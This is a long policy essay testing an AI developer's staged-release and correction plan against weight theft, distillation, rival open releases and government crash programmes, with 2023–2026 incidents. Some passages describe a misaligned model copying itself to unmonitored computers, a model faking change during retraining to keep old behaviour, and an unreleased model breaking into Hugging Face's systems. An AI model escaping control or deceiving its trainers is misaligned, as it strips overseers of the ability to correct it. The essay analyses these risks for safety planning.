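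## Testing the plan against theft or leakage of the weights

A company can lose its lead before any rival has trained an equal model, because copying the weights takes hours rather than the months that training takes. The company's loss depends on what others obtain. A state may copy the weights and keep the theft secret, or someone may post them online. Intruders may use the model through someone else's account without obtaining the weights, and a rival may distil its own model from the model's answers.

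| What happens | Staged scaling | Reversible deployment | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state secretly copies the weights | Lost for the state's copy | Lost for the state's copy | The copy obeys the state |
| Someone publishes the weights | Lost for every outside copy | Lost for every outside copy | Each copy obeys whoever runs it |
| Intruders get access but no weights | Bypassed until the company cuts them off | Survives | Survives |
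| A rival distils the model | Survives, with a shorter lead | Survives, but doesn't reach the rival's model | Survives, but doesn't reach the rival's model |

The company keeps control of its own copy in every row, but the event is a full common-mode failure for the outside copies in the top two rows.

### Leaked weights and stolen access

The best-known leak of model weights followed Meta's announcement of a language model called LLaMA in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove copies from private computers. That March, researchers at Stanford University showed how cheaply anyone with the weights could change such a model. For less than $600, they retrained the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, using example answers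 from an OpenAI model.

RAND (2024), a US research organization, describes the leak of Meta's LLaMA, one of the most capable models of its time, as irreversible, and counts a leaked model from the French company Mistral as arguably a second case. Meta lost little from the leak and released LLaMA's successor for free in July 2023. A company would suffer more from the leak of a model that could carry out cyberattacks.

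In April 2026, an unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company launched its program for trusted defenders, but took no weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect their models, traces the incident to a contractor's access, which the group used to reach the model. Staged release had failed, since people who hadn't been vetted were using the model, but the model still ran only on computers that Anthropic could control. A developer in that position can close the account and change the model, though it can't take back answers the intruders have already saved.

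Stolen access can also prove more serious than it first appears. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 business customers, noticed that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, the company reported no sign of unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets in its first notice. On 24 October intruders got in again, this time through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines.

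On 9 November, 34 days after noticing the first breach, Fireworks disclosed that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) ties this loss to the early October breach. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the models as a few customers' unfinished weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a criminal group that was after money. Such groups often resell access to other people's models, so the weights may not have been the target.

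Anthropic's trouble came through a contractor, and the Fireworks customers lost their weights through their supplier, whose own second break-in came through one of its suppliers. In week 10, the example plan gives the model to vetted partners because more users find more flaws, but each partner is also another way for an intruder to get in. The plan can reduce this risk by letting partners use the model only through an interface. If an intruder then steals a partner's password, the company can cut off the access, which it couldn't do if the intruder had a copy of the weights.

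### Distilled capability

An attacker can distill a model by sending it many questions through ordinary accounts, without breaking in. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also send, so a single account need not look suspicious. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

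In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlights the charge that Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

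China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporters. China's commerce ministry argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

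In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with the help of Anthropic's Fable. The closest thing to a company reply came from Randy Xia, a Moonshot team member, who retorted that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a leading model in 15 days. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports the exchange. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who also thought the evidence was lacking.

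Xia's joke is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from nothing but Fable's answers, but a weaker one to the claim that Moonshot used them to improve a model it had nearly finished. The dates are also uncertain, since Cloutier and colleagues use figures that put Fable's release in early June, which would give Moonshot about five weeks. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after both. They may mean later updates of V3 and R1. It is fairly likely that large-scale distillation took place, since several American developers reported it separately, but it is quite unclear how much the Chinese models owe to it.

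For a correction plan, distillation is more like a rival's progress than like theft of the weights. The company's own model is untouched, and the new model has a developer who can test and correct it, at least until that developer publishes the weights. But Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can pass on a model's abilities while weakening the limits on their use.

In the example plan, a rival without inside help can't start distilling the model until the public release in week 18, but it can start in week 10 if a vetted partner shares its account. The three agencies advise developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share findings with other companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An honest customer who came under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing why.

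### Whom a stolen model obeys

The usual definition of corrigibility takes for granted that a system's creators are the people running it, and after a theft they aren't.

Suppose the example company has done this part of its job perfectly, so its model shuts down when told to and never resists retraining. A thief then starts a copy on private computers. The copy gets its instructions through the same channels as before, but the thief now writes them. It shuts down if the thief orders it to, and it doesn't resist if the thief retrains it to help with break-ins. The theft didn't change the weights, but the ability to correct this copy has passed from the owner to the thief.

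The company could try to train the model to accept correction from nobody else, perhaps by teaching it to obey only commands that carry a secret signature. This might frustrate a careless thief, but a competent one could retrain the model without its cooperation, because a separate program adjusts the weights. To resist, the model would have to appear to change during retraining and return to its old behavior afterwards. The same ability makes an incorrigible system dangerous to its owner, so the company would have to trust the model never to mistake its owner for a thief. Even if a stolen copy resisted the thief, the owner still couldn't reach it to fix any flaws.

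The earlier table of conditions lists corrigibility as "unreliable" for outside copies, though "lost" is more accurate for the owner. Corrigibility may still work well for whoever holds the copy. That is bad if the holder wants to misuse the model, but good if the worry is an accident, because a state that has stolen a flawed model has its own reasons to repair it, and a corrigible copy won't resist.

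*Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee's short list of possible motives, includes theft by the model itself. A misaligned model might copy itself to computers that nobody monitors. Corrigibility helps the owner before such a loss, since a corrigible model would not try to leave. Once an incorrigible model has left, neither the owner nor a human thief is in a position to correct it.

### How well developers guard the weights

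Developers and their critics can use RAND's study as a common standard for judging security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways someone could get at the weights. These range from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribed employees, tampered equipment and physical break-ins. Most have precedents in attacks on other computer systems. The researchers included a few without a public precedent because experts thought them likely or knew of secret cases.

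They also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and asked the experts how feasible each attack would be for each class. Each of the five security levels corresponds to one of these classes.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
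| 4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their routine operations |
| 5 | The very best of these organizations, in operations to which they give top priority |

The scores are rough averages of experts' opinions, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The classes are points on a continuous scale, so completing a checklist doesn't suddenly make a company safe from attacks by states.

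*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 in 2026. This is one essay's judgement, and the companies publish too little for an outsider to check it thoroughly. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes one level 4 measure, letting computers run only approved programs. It also describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, but Anthropic enforces them in the network, while level 4 calls for enforcement in hardware. According to the essay, there is less public detail about OpenAI, and Anthropic's published roadmap shows a gap between its present security and where it hopes to be in about a year.

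Limits on outgoing data are useful because the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the company caps the connection at a hundredth of that speed, the same copy takes more than 18 days, which gives someone a fair chance of noticing and stopping it before the thief has all the weights.

If the level 3 estimate is right, companies can expect to stop most criminals and dishonest employees but not a determined state. A state is also the thief most likely to keep the theft secret. RAND could name one or two leaks by 2024, and these became public because the models turned up on the internet. A theft that stayed secret would not be on that list, so the list's shortness is weak evidence that states haven't tried.

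The estimate may also become outdated. RAND's experts judged in 2024 what each class of attacker could do, and the same essay warns that models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may already rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. A criminal gang with such a model might manage attacks that the experts expected only from a state. Defenders can use the models too, but a company that stays at level 3 will probably stop fewer attackers each year.

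### A theft in week 10

Suppose a state copies the example company's complete weights in week 10, just before the vetted partners start using the model. The model has a serious flaw, which the partners will find in week 14.

The lead over this thief now ends in week 10, however long it was before. The plan needs 18 weeks without corrections, so its slack against the thief is −8 weeks. The table uses the leads from the measured lags.

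| Lag of open models | Lead without a theft, in weeks | Slack without a theft | Slack against the thief | Weeks the thief gains on open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 17 | −1 | −8 | 7 |
| 4 months | 25 | 7 | −8 | 15 |
| 7 months | 38 | 20 | −8 | 28 |
| 10 months | 51 | 33 | −8 | 41 |

Even a company with a ten-month lag, which had planned on time for four corrections, now has time for none.

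Suppose first that the company detects the theft. An alarm goes off and the head of security cuts the outside connections within an hour, but the thief has already copied the weights. The company can no longer correct the stolen model. Nearly everything else still works. Partners start on schedule and find the flaw in week 14, and the company repairs it and releases a sound model in week 26. By then the thief has had the flawed one for 16 weeks. Because the company knows about the theft, it can tell the government what the stolen model can do, warn likely victims, and give defenders early access. It can also fix the security hole before its next model is worth stealing.

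In this version, the danger comes from the company's own response to the theft. Banerjee assumes that a company whose unreleased model appeared in a thief's paid service would release its own best model and win on price. In the example, that could mean skipping the partners' eight weeks, and the flaw would then reach every customer. The theft added no flaw to the company's copy, but it also gives no reason to test that copy less. A plan should therefore specify in advance who may shorten the stages after a theft, and for what reasons. Embarrassment is not a good reason, but getting a hacking model to defenders sooner could be.

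If nobody notices the theft, the company behaves exactly as it would have done without one. With a four-month lag, it thinks that repairing the flaw will leave it one week short, but against the thief it is 16 weeks short. It has no reason to warn anyone outside about the flaw, since it believes that only its staff and partners have ever used the model. The security hole also stays open, so the thief can come back for the repaired version and then for the next model, ending the company's lead each time.

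The company might never learn that its weights were stolen. Banerjee suggests that the developer train the model to give a secret response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service. This works only if the thief offers the model to the public, and a state that wants to avoid a diplomatic row has no reason to do that.

What happened to Fireworks in the autumn suggests an intermediate case, where a company notices the intruder at once but discovers the loss much later. With the same 34-day delay, the example company would notice a break-in during week 10 but not learn that the weights had been stolen until near the end of week 14. By then, its partners would have found the flaw, and its managers would have planned the repair on the assumption that the weights were still secure. It would be safer to assume the weights have been copied as soon as an intruder reaches the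 computers that hold them, and to drop that assumption only when investigators can rule out copying.

### What a thief gains

There are serious arguments, many of them made by Banerjee, that theft of the weights matters less than it seems. A thief would have the model but not the data centers, so it would struggle to sell the model more cheaply than the owner does. It could learn from the weights how the model is built but little about how to train a better one, although a thief who can reach the weights has probably taken research secrets as well. And if an open model of equal ability is only two months away, waiting for it is easier than stealing. Computing power is also unevenly spread. Just Security cites an October 2025 estimate that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%.

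The objection is convincing for a thief who wants to run a business, but other uses need far less computing power. RAND put the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, and the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $100,000 buys 20 billion tokens. Newer models may cost more to run, but someone planning a single cyberattack needs only a tiny fraction of that many tokens. Thieves also don't have to own the computers. They can rent them or steal time on them, as the intruders at Fireworks did when they ran their own programs on its development machines.

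A thief also seems to need little know-how, judging by the Stanford group's $600, and in some cases needs none. Companies keep versions of their models without safeguards so that testers can see the worst the models can do. The example company would probably have made one for its first four weeks of tests, and a thief who found it in week 10 would have no safeguards to remove.

A state with a research program of its own may gain the most. Fourteen percent of the world's best computing capacity is plenty for running a stolen model inside a few laboratories. Banerjee's example is an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. A state that stole it could use it to narrow the gap in training methods as well, even though the weights themselves contain few of those methods. The experiments would require computing power, so a state with little of it would gain less, but most countries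 with the best hackers are not short of it.

The harm from a theft therefore depends on the model's lead over open rivals and on what the model can do. If the stolen model is an office assistant and open rivals are two months behind, the thief saves seven weeks and the owner suffers mainly embarrassment. If it is an unreleased model that can speed up research or break into networks, and open rivals are seven months behind, the thief gains 28 weeks in which no one else outside the company has anything like it.

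## Testing the plan against a rival's release

If a rival publishes an equally capable model, the company loses its lead, just as it would if its own model were stolen. But no outsider has a copy of the company's model, so all three correction options still work on it. Nobody has to detect the event, because the rival announces it.

Once a rival has released its model's weights, holding the company's own model back prevents less harm, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can download the rival's. The company also loses more customers by waiting, because they can switch to the rival. Its managers therefore have a reason to skip stages, and they face similar pressure from a rival that keeps its weights private.

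### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to a world that already contains the others. A manager who wants to release early might argue like this:

1. The rival's model already gives anyone a certain dangerous ability, such as finding security holes in software.
2. People who want to do harm with this ability can get it there.
3. If our model offers the same ability with weaker safeguards, it adds little harm.
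4. Our safeguards and our waiting cost money and keep a useful product from honest users.
5. We should therefore relax them.

Judging a model's risk relative to competitors' models is sometimes right. A filter that refuses questions a library book would answer annoys honest users and protects nobody. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI analysis, describes marginal risk as often appropriate because it measures how much a model increases risk. It names six companies whose safety frameworks take competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

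To establish step 1, the company has to test the rival's model for the particular ability and confirm that its safeguards are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that companies may lack the information to do this. It is easier with an open model, which the company can download and test itself. But a model that matches the company's on a general index may still be well behind on the dangerous ability. GLM-5.2 was at most two months behind on one kind of test and almost seven months behind on another.

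Step 3 assumes that everyone the company turns away will go to the rival. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people want a model's help with break-ins, and the company's filters block 90 of them. Before the rival's release, all 90 give up. Afterwards, 60 of them download the open model and 30 still give up, because they lack the computers, the skill or the patience. The filters now prevent 30 break-ins instead of 90, but dropping them would still help 30 more people break in. If other companies sell cheap access to the open model, the number who give up could easily fall to 10. The argument is most convincing for skilled attackers, who would get hold of the open model anyway, and least convincing for amateurs.

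A bigger weakness is that the argument covers only misuse. Suppose the company's new agent has a flaw that makes it delete customers' backups when it runs short of disk space. A rival's release doesn't make this flaw less harmful, since the open model isn't deleting those backups. Any flaws in the open model would add to the harm. Much of staged scaling exists to find such mistakes, and the marginal-risk argument gives no reason to look for them less carefully.

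### When each company cites the other

Two companies that both use the argument can lower their standards together. Suppose companies A and B each let through 1% of dangerous requests. B gets careless and lets through 2%. A reasons that anyone it blocks can try B, so it relaxes its filters until it also lets through 2%. B sees that A is no better, decides that repairing its filters would achieve little, and relaxes them further to save money. At every step, each company can truthfully say that the other already lets dangerous requests through.

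A company could promise to relax its safeguards only when this adds no meaningful risk, but small increases add up. If each company regards a 10% increase in total risk as too small to matter, ten such increases in a row multiply the risk by about 2.6.

A stricter promise, to remain safer than whichever rival the company cites, would stop this decline in safety. A could then relax only to just under 2%, and B, now the less safe of the two, couldn't cite A at all. But this works only if both companies measure safety in the same way. Suppose A's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and its account checks stop 80% of the rest, while B's filters stop 80% and its account checks stop 95% of the rest. Each lets through 1 request in 100. A compares filters, finds it is far ahead, and relaxes its own to 85%. B compares account checks and does the same. Each still believes it is the safer company,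 but both now let through 3 in 100.

The simplest solution would be for a company to keep its standards whatever its rivals do. Anthropic used to promise roughly this but stopped, for reasons it gives in its current policy. If one developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

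The reply is a strong objection to a pause that lasts until every rival becomes careful, because that pause might never end. It is a much weaker objection to finishing an 8-week stage or repair. A company that releases a sound model two months late still has its researchers, its computers and most of its customers, and it can study the model in the meantime.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also believes that a careful company can lead others to act more responsibly. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He thinks this "race to the top" works best when the careful company is in the lead, but still works when it is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the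 Frontier Essay*, takes that as a reason not to race for the lead, since a company that races induces others to race too. If a company in second place can still influence others, it loses less from a short delay than the lone-pause argument suggests.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and argues that it therefore has room to slow down. That may well be true of the country, but it doesn't reassure an American company worried about an American rival with just as much computing power.

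### What companies have put in writing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has the clearest clause on a rival's release. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and "Critical" capability opens a new one. If another developer creates or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

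These conditions are good because they include the promise that keeps safeguards from gradually weakening, and the shared information could expose a disagreement about how to measure safety. But rivals' models can also affect ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and this part of the framework doesn't require an announcement. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence the decision without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

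The update divided AI safety experts, though several praised OpenAI for publishing it, according to Fortune (2025). The clause may not last much longer, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The appendix on competitors in Anthropic's policy contains three promises. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could take over AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic promises to delay such a model while Anthropic has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, it also promises to delay until it is at least as safe as they are. The third promise is to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard when Anthropic could do so as cheaply as the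 competitor, but not necessarily to delay anything for it.

Suppose a single careless rival publishes the weights of a highly capable model. In the appendix, Anthropic promises a delay if it is alone in the lead or if all its competitors are careful. Neither promise applies here, because the release ends Anthropic's lead and the rival isn't careful, yet this is the case that worries people most. Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

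The policy is stricter about how the company may use the marginal-risk argument. The company must admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what rivals already offer. It must also publish a report that compares its models and safeguards with its competitors', explains how the comparison affected the decision, and describes what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must all agree. These requirements are useful because they would slow down a manager who wanted to skip a stage within days of a rival's release.

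The main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for dropping its earlier commitment to pause did not include a rival's release. One was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. By the time such studies ended, stronger models were out. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone, such as protection against the best state hackers. If those reasons are sincere, a unilateral promise to stop can become impractical without any external shock.

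Google DeepMind similarly describes AI safety as "a global public good" that is most effective when the whole industry adopts it, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the September 2025 version. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. DeepMind would therefore decide for itself whether a rival is careless, even though it would lose sales by waiting.

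OpenAI's 2018 Charter took the opposite approach to all of these. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise covered only rivals OpenAI judged careful, so it would not have applied to a reckless open release. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside.

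In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. When a rival has just released its model, the lack of clear rules about who decides may matter more than the other gaps.

### What companies have done

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, 11 days after R1. But Altman had said before R1 appeared that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so that release may have been on schedule. The episode shows that a company's first instinct may be to speed up its releases, but it is weaker evidence that anyone skipped a test.

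In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, so even a developer of open models can hold one back when rivals are close. But two weeks is half the length of the example company's first round of laboratory tests, and the developer of an open model must complete all its stages before publication.

OpenAI slowed down the same month. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had early evidence that another, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its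 largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level.

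In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest part of training, for its next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company wanted at least six more weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and was not reacting to a security incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson's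 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Anthropic had also postponed some public releases because its filters against misuse weren't good enough yet, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

The six-week delay may have slowed Anthropic very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Although this is disappointing for someone who wants AI to arrive later, it is rather encouraging for a correction plan, because the security and alignment teams still get six weeks, and a company is more likely to repeat a delay that barely slows it.

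These cases show that companies can keep or even add stages while they compete. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's index in October, so Anthropic accepted its delay without a clear lead. But neither company was responding to a rival's release. OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and Anthropic acted after its main rivals had publicly agreed that everyone should slow down. Nobody had just published the weights of a model as good as their best. The closest case to that is the release of R1, after which OpenAI publicly promised faster releases. Companies have kept staging through several months of ordinary competition, but they haven't yet been tested by the situation in the example below.

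### A comparable open model in week 12

Suppose a rival publishes an open model of equal ability in week 12 of the example plan, when the vetted partners have been using the company's model for two weeks. As in the theft example, that model has a serious flaw that the partners will find in week 14. The lead turns out to be 12 weeks, which gives a slack of −6 weeks without corrections and −14 weeks with one.

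The company has at least three choices.

| Decision in week 12 | Who meets the flaw | When a sound model comes out | Release date if there were no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 8 weeks of partner use | Partners | Week 26 | Week 18 |
| Cut partner use to 4 weeks | Partners, who find it just in time | Week 22 | Week 14 |
| Release to everyone at once | All customers, for about 2 weeks | Week 22 | Week 12 |

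If the model is sound, skipping the rest of the partner stage gains six weeks. If the model is flawed, releasing it immediately doesn't produce a sound model any sooner than shortening the stage would, because the 8-week repair still starts in week 14. The company sells a flawed product for two weeks and then has to withdraw it, which is embarrassing.

The bottom row is based on customers needing as long as the partners to find the flaw, but they might be quicker. OpenAI took about three days to recognize the problem with its flattering update, and at that speed the example company would have a sound model between weeks 20 and 21. Finding the flaw sooner is an advantage of releasing early, provided the harm can be undone. Restoring the previous model ends flattery within a day, but it doesn't bring back deleted backups. In week 12, the company doesn't know whether its model has a flaw or,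 if it does, whether the harm could be undone.

The outcome in the middle row depends on luck. If the partners had taken five weeks to find the flaw instead of four, the flaw would have reached every customer.

A better choice would apply the marginal-risk argument only to vetting. The partner stage keeps a dangerous ability away from people who might misuse it and gives the company time to watch for flaws. Once the open model offers the same ability, strict vetting protects fewer people. If the company's own tests confirm that the open model does offer it, the company could admit 500 partners in week 12 instead of 50, while still watching for the full 8 weeks and keeping the power to cut off any partner. More partners would probably find the flaw sooner, too.

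Withdrawing the model later also needs more care than before, because customers who lose a product may move to the open model, which nobody monitors. Restoring the previous version within a day keeps some of them under the company's safeguards, but others will leave anyway because that version is weaker than the open model.

A plan should also allow for this decision coming up often. Between June and November 2026, developers in China published the weights of at least four strong models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most such releases won't match a company's newest unreleased model, but managers under pressure may be tempted to treat them as if they did. A company that cut its partner stage to four weeks for each release would soon be following a 14-week plan in practice, even if its written plan was longer.

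## Testing the plan against a geopolitical crisis and a crash programme

After a theft or a rival's release, the example company could still finish all 18 weeks of its plan if its managers accepted the consequences. In a geopolitical crisis, the managers may not get to choose. A government that fears losing a war, or a race it considers just as important, may start a crash programme, an effort to reach a capability as fast as possible with normal checks relaxed. Even if the weights are secure and the nearest rival is months behind, the authority to stop would then belong to people who think stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

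A government running a crash programme would probably shorten the tests first. Once armed forces or a power grid depend on the model, the government can also refuse to let the company withdraw it. Secrecy makes both problems worse, because outside researchers can't examine a classified system and staff who find a flaw may not be free to report it. The model may remain corrigible in the technical sense that it shuts down when the people in charge tell it to, but they may no longer be willing to shut it down.

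### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A recent American dispute shows that much of this can happen without a crash programme. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for the latter. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

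According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept on 24 February. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies in the national interest, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk.

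The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

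For a correction plan, the legal outcome matters less than how the military runs Claude. Once Anthropic supplies the model, it can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's ban on the two uses was only a term in a contract. The company had already given up its power to withdraw the model from these networks before the dispute began.

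The Pentagon has an understandable reason for wanting this. One of its memos warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government has since backed away from the claim that Anthropic has such access. But the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if the supplier means no harm. An army can't easily rely on a system that a company might switch off during a battle, so a developer that sells to an army may have to let it decide whether to withdraw the system.

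The customer may be slow to use that power. When President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, the government's personnel office blocked it the same day, but the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop, presumably because it had built Claude into more of its systems. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the transition, even though the government was calling Claude a security risk.

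Courts may be too slow as well. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the two judgments came about 24 and 29 weeks later, while the example company's whole plan takes 18 weeks. Judges can suspend a government decision sooner, but in April the appeals court declined to do so, partly because the country was in "an active military conflict". The kind of crisis in which a company most needs a court's help may therefore also make that help harder to get.

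None of this amounted to a crash programme, since the Pentagon didn't seize a model or order anyone to skip a test. The Pentagon also works with its cloud suppliers to test new Claude models before using them. Anthropic was able to refuse, although its refusal did little to keep AI out of the disputed uses. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

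### Two historical comparisons

The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists had petitioned President Truman in July to hold back, but the petition went through secret military channels and apparently never reached him.

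The Manhattan Project was a crash programme, but it still ran some tests. Its engineers doubted that the plutonium bomb would work, so they exploded one in the desert. They trusted the simpler uranium design enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test. A crash programme has a strong reason to check whether its weapon works, and less reason to look for harm that doesn't affect performance. An AI crash programme might therefore catch an agent that fails mid-mission but miss one that works well while deceiving its makers.

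The comparison has limits. The project's original reason no longer applied, but the United States was still at war with Japan. The government also ran the project from the start, whereas today's leading AI models belong to companies that have other customers and can sue the government.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. Two months later, the United States tried to launch one on a Vanguard rocket, which rose about a metre and exploded on live television. The rocket was a test vehicle, the first Vanguard with all three stages active, but the White House had announced the launch and the public expected it to succeed. The Americans also sped up their missile programmes because they feared that the Soviets led in long-range missiles, a lead that turned out not to exist.

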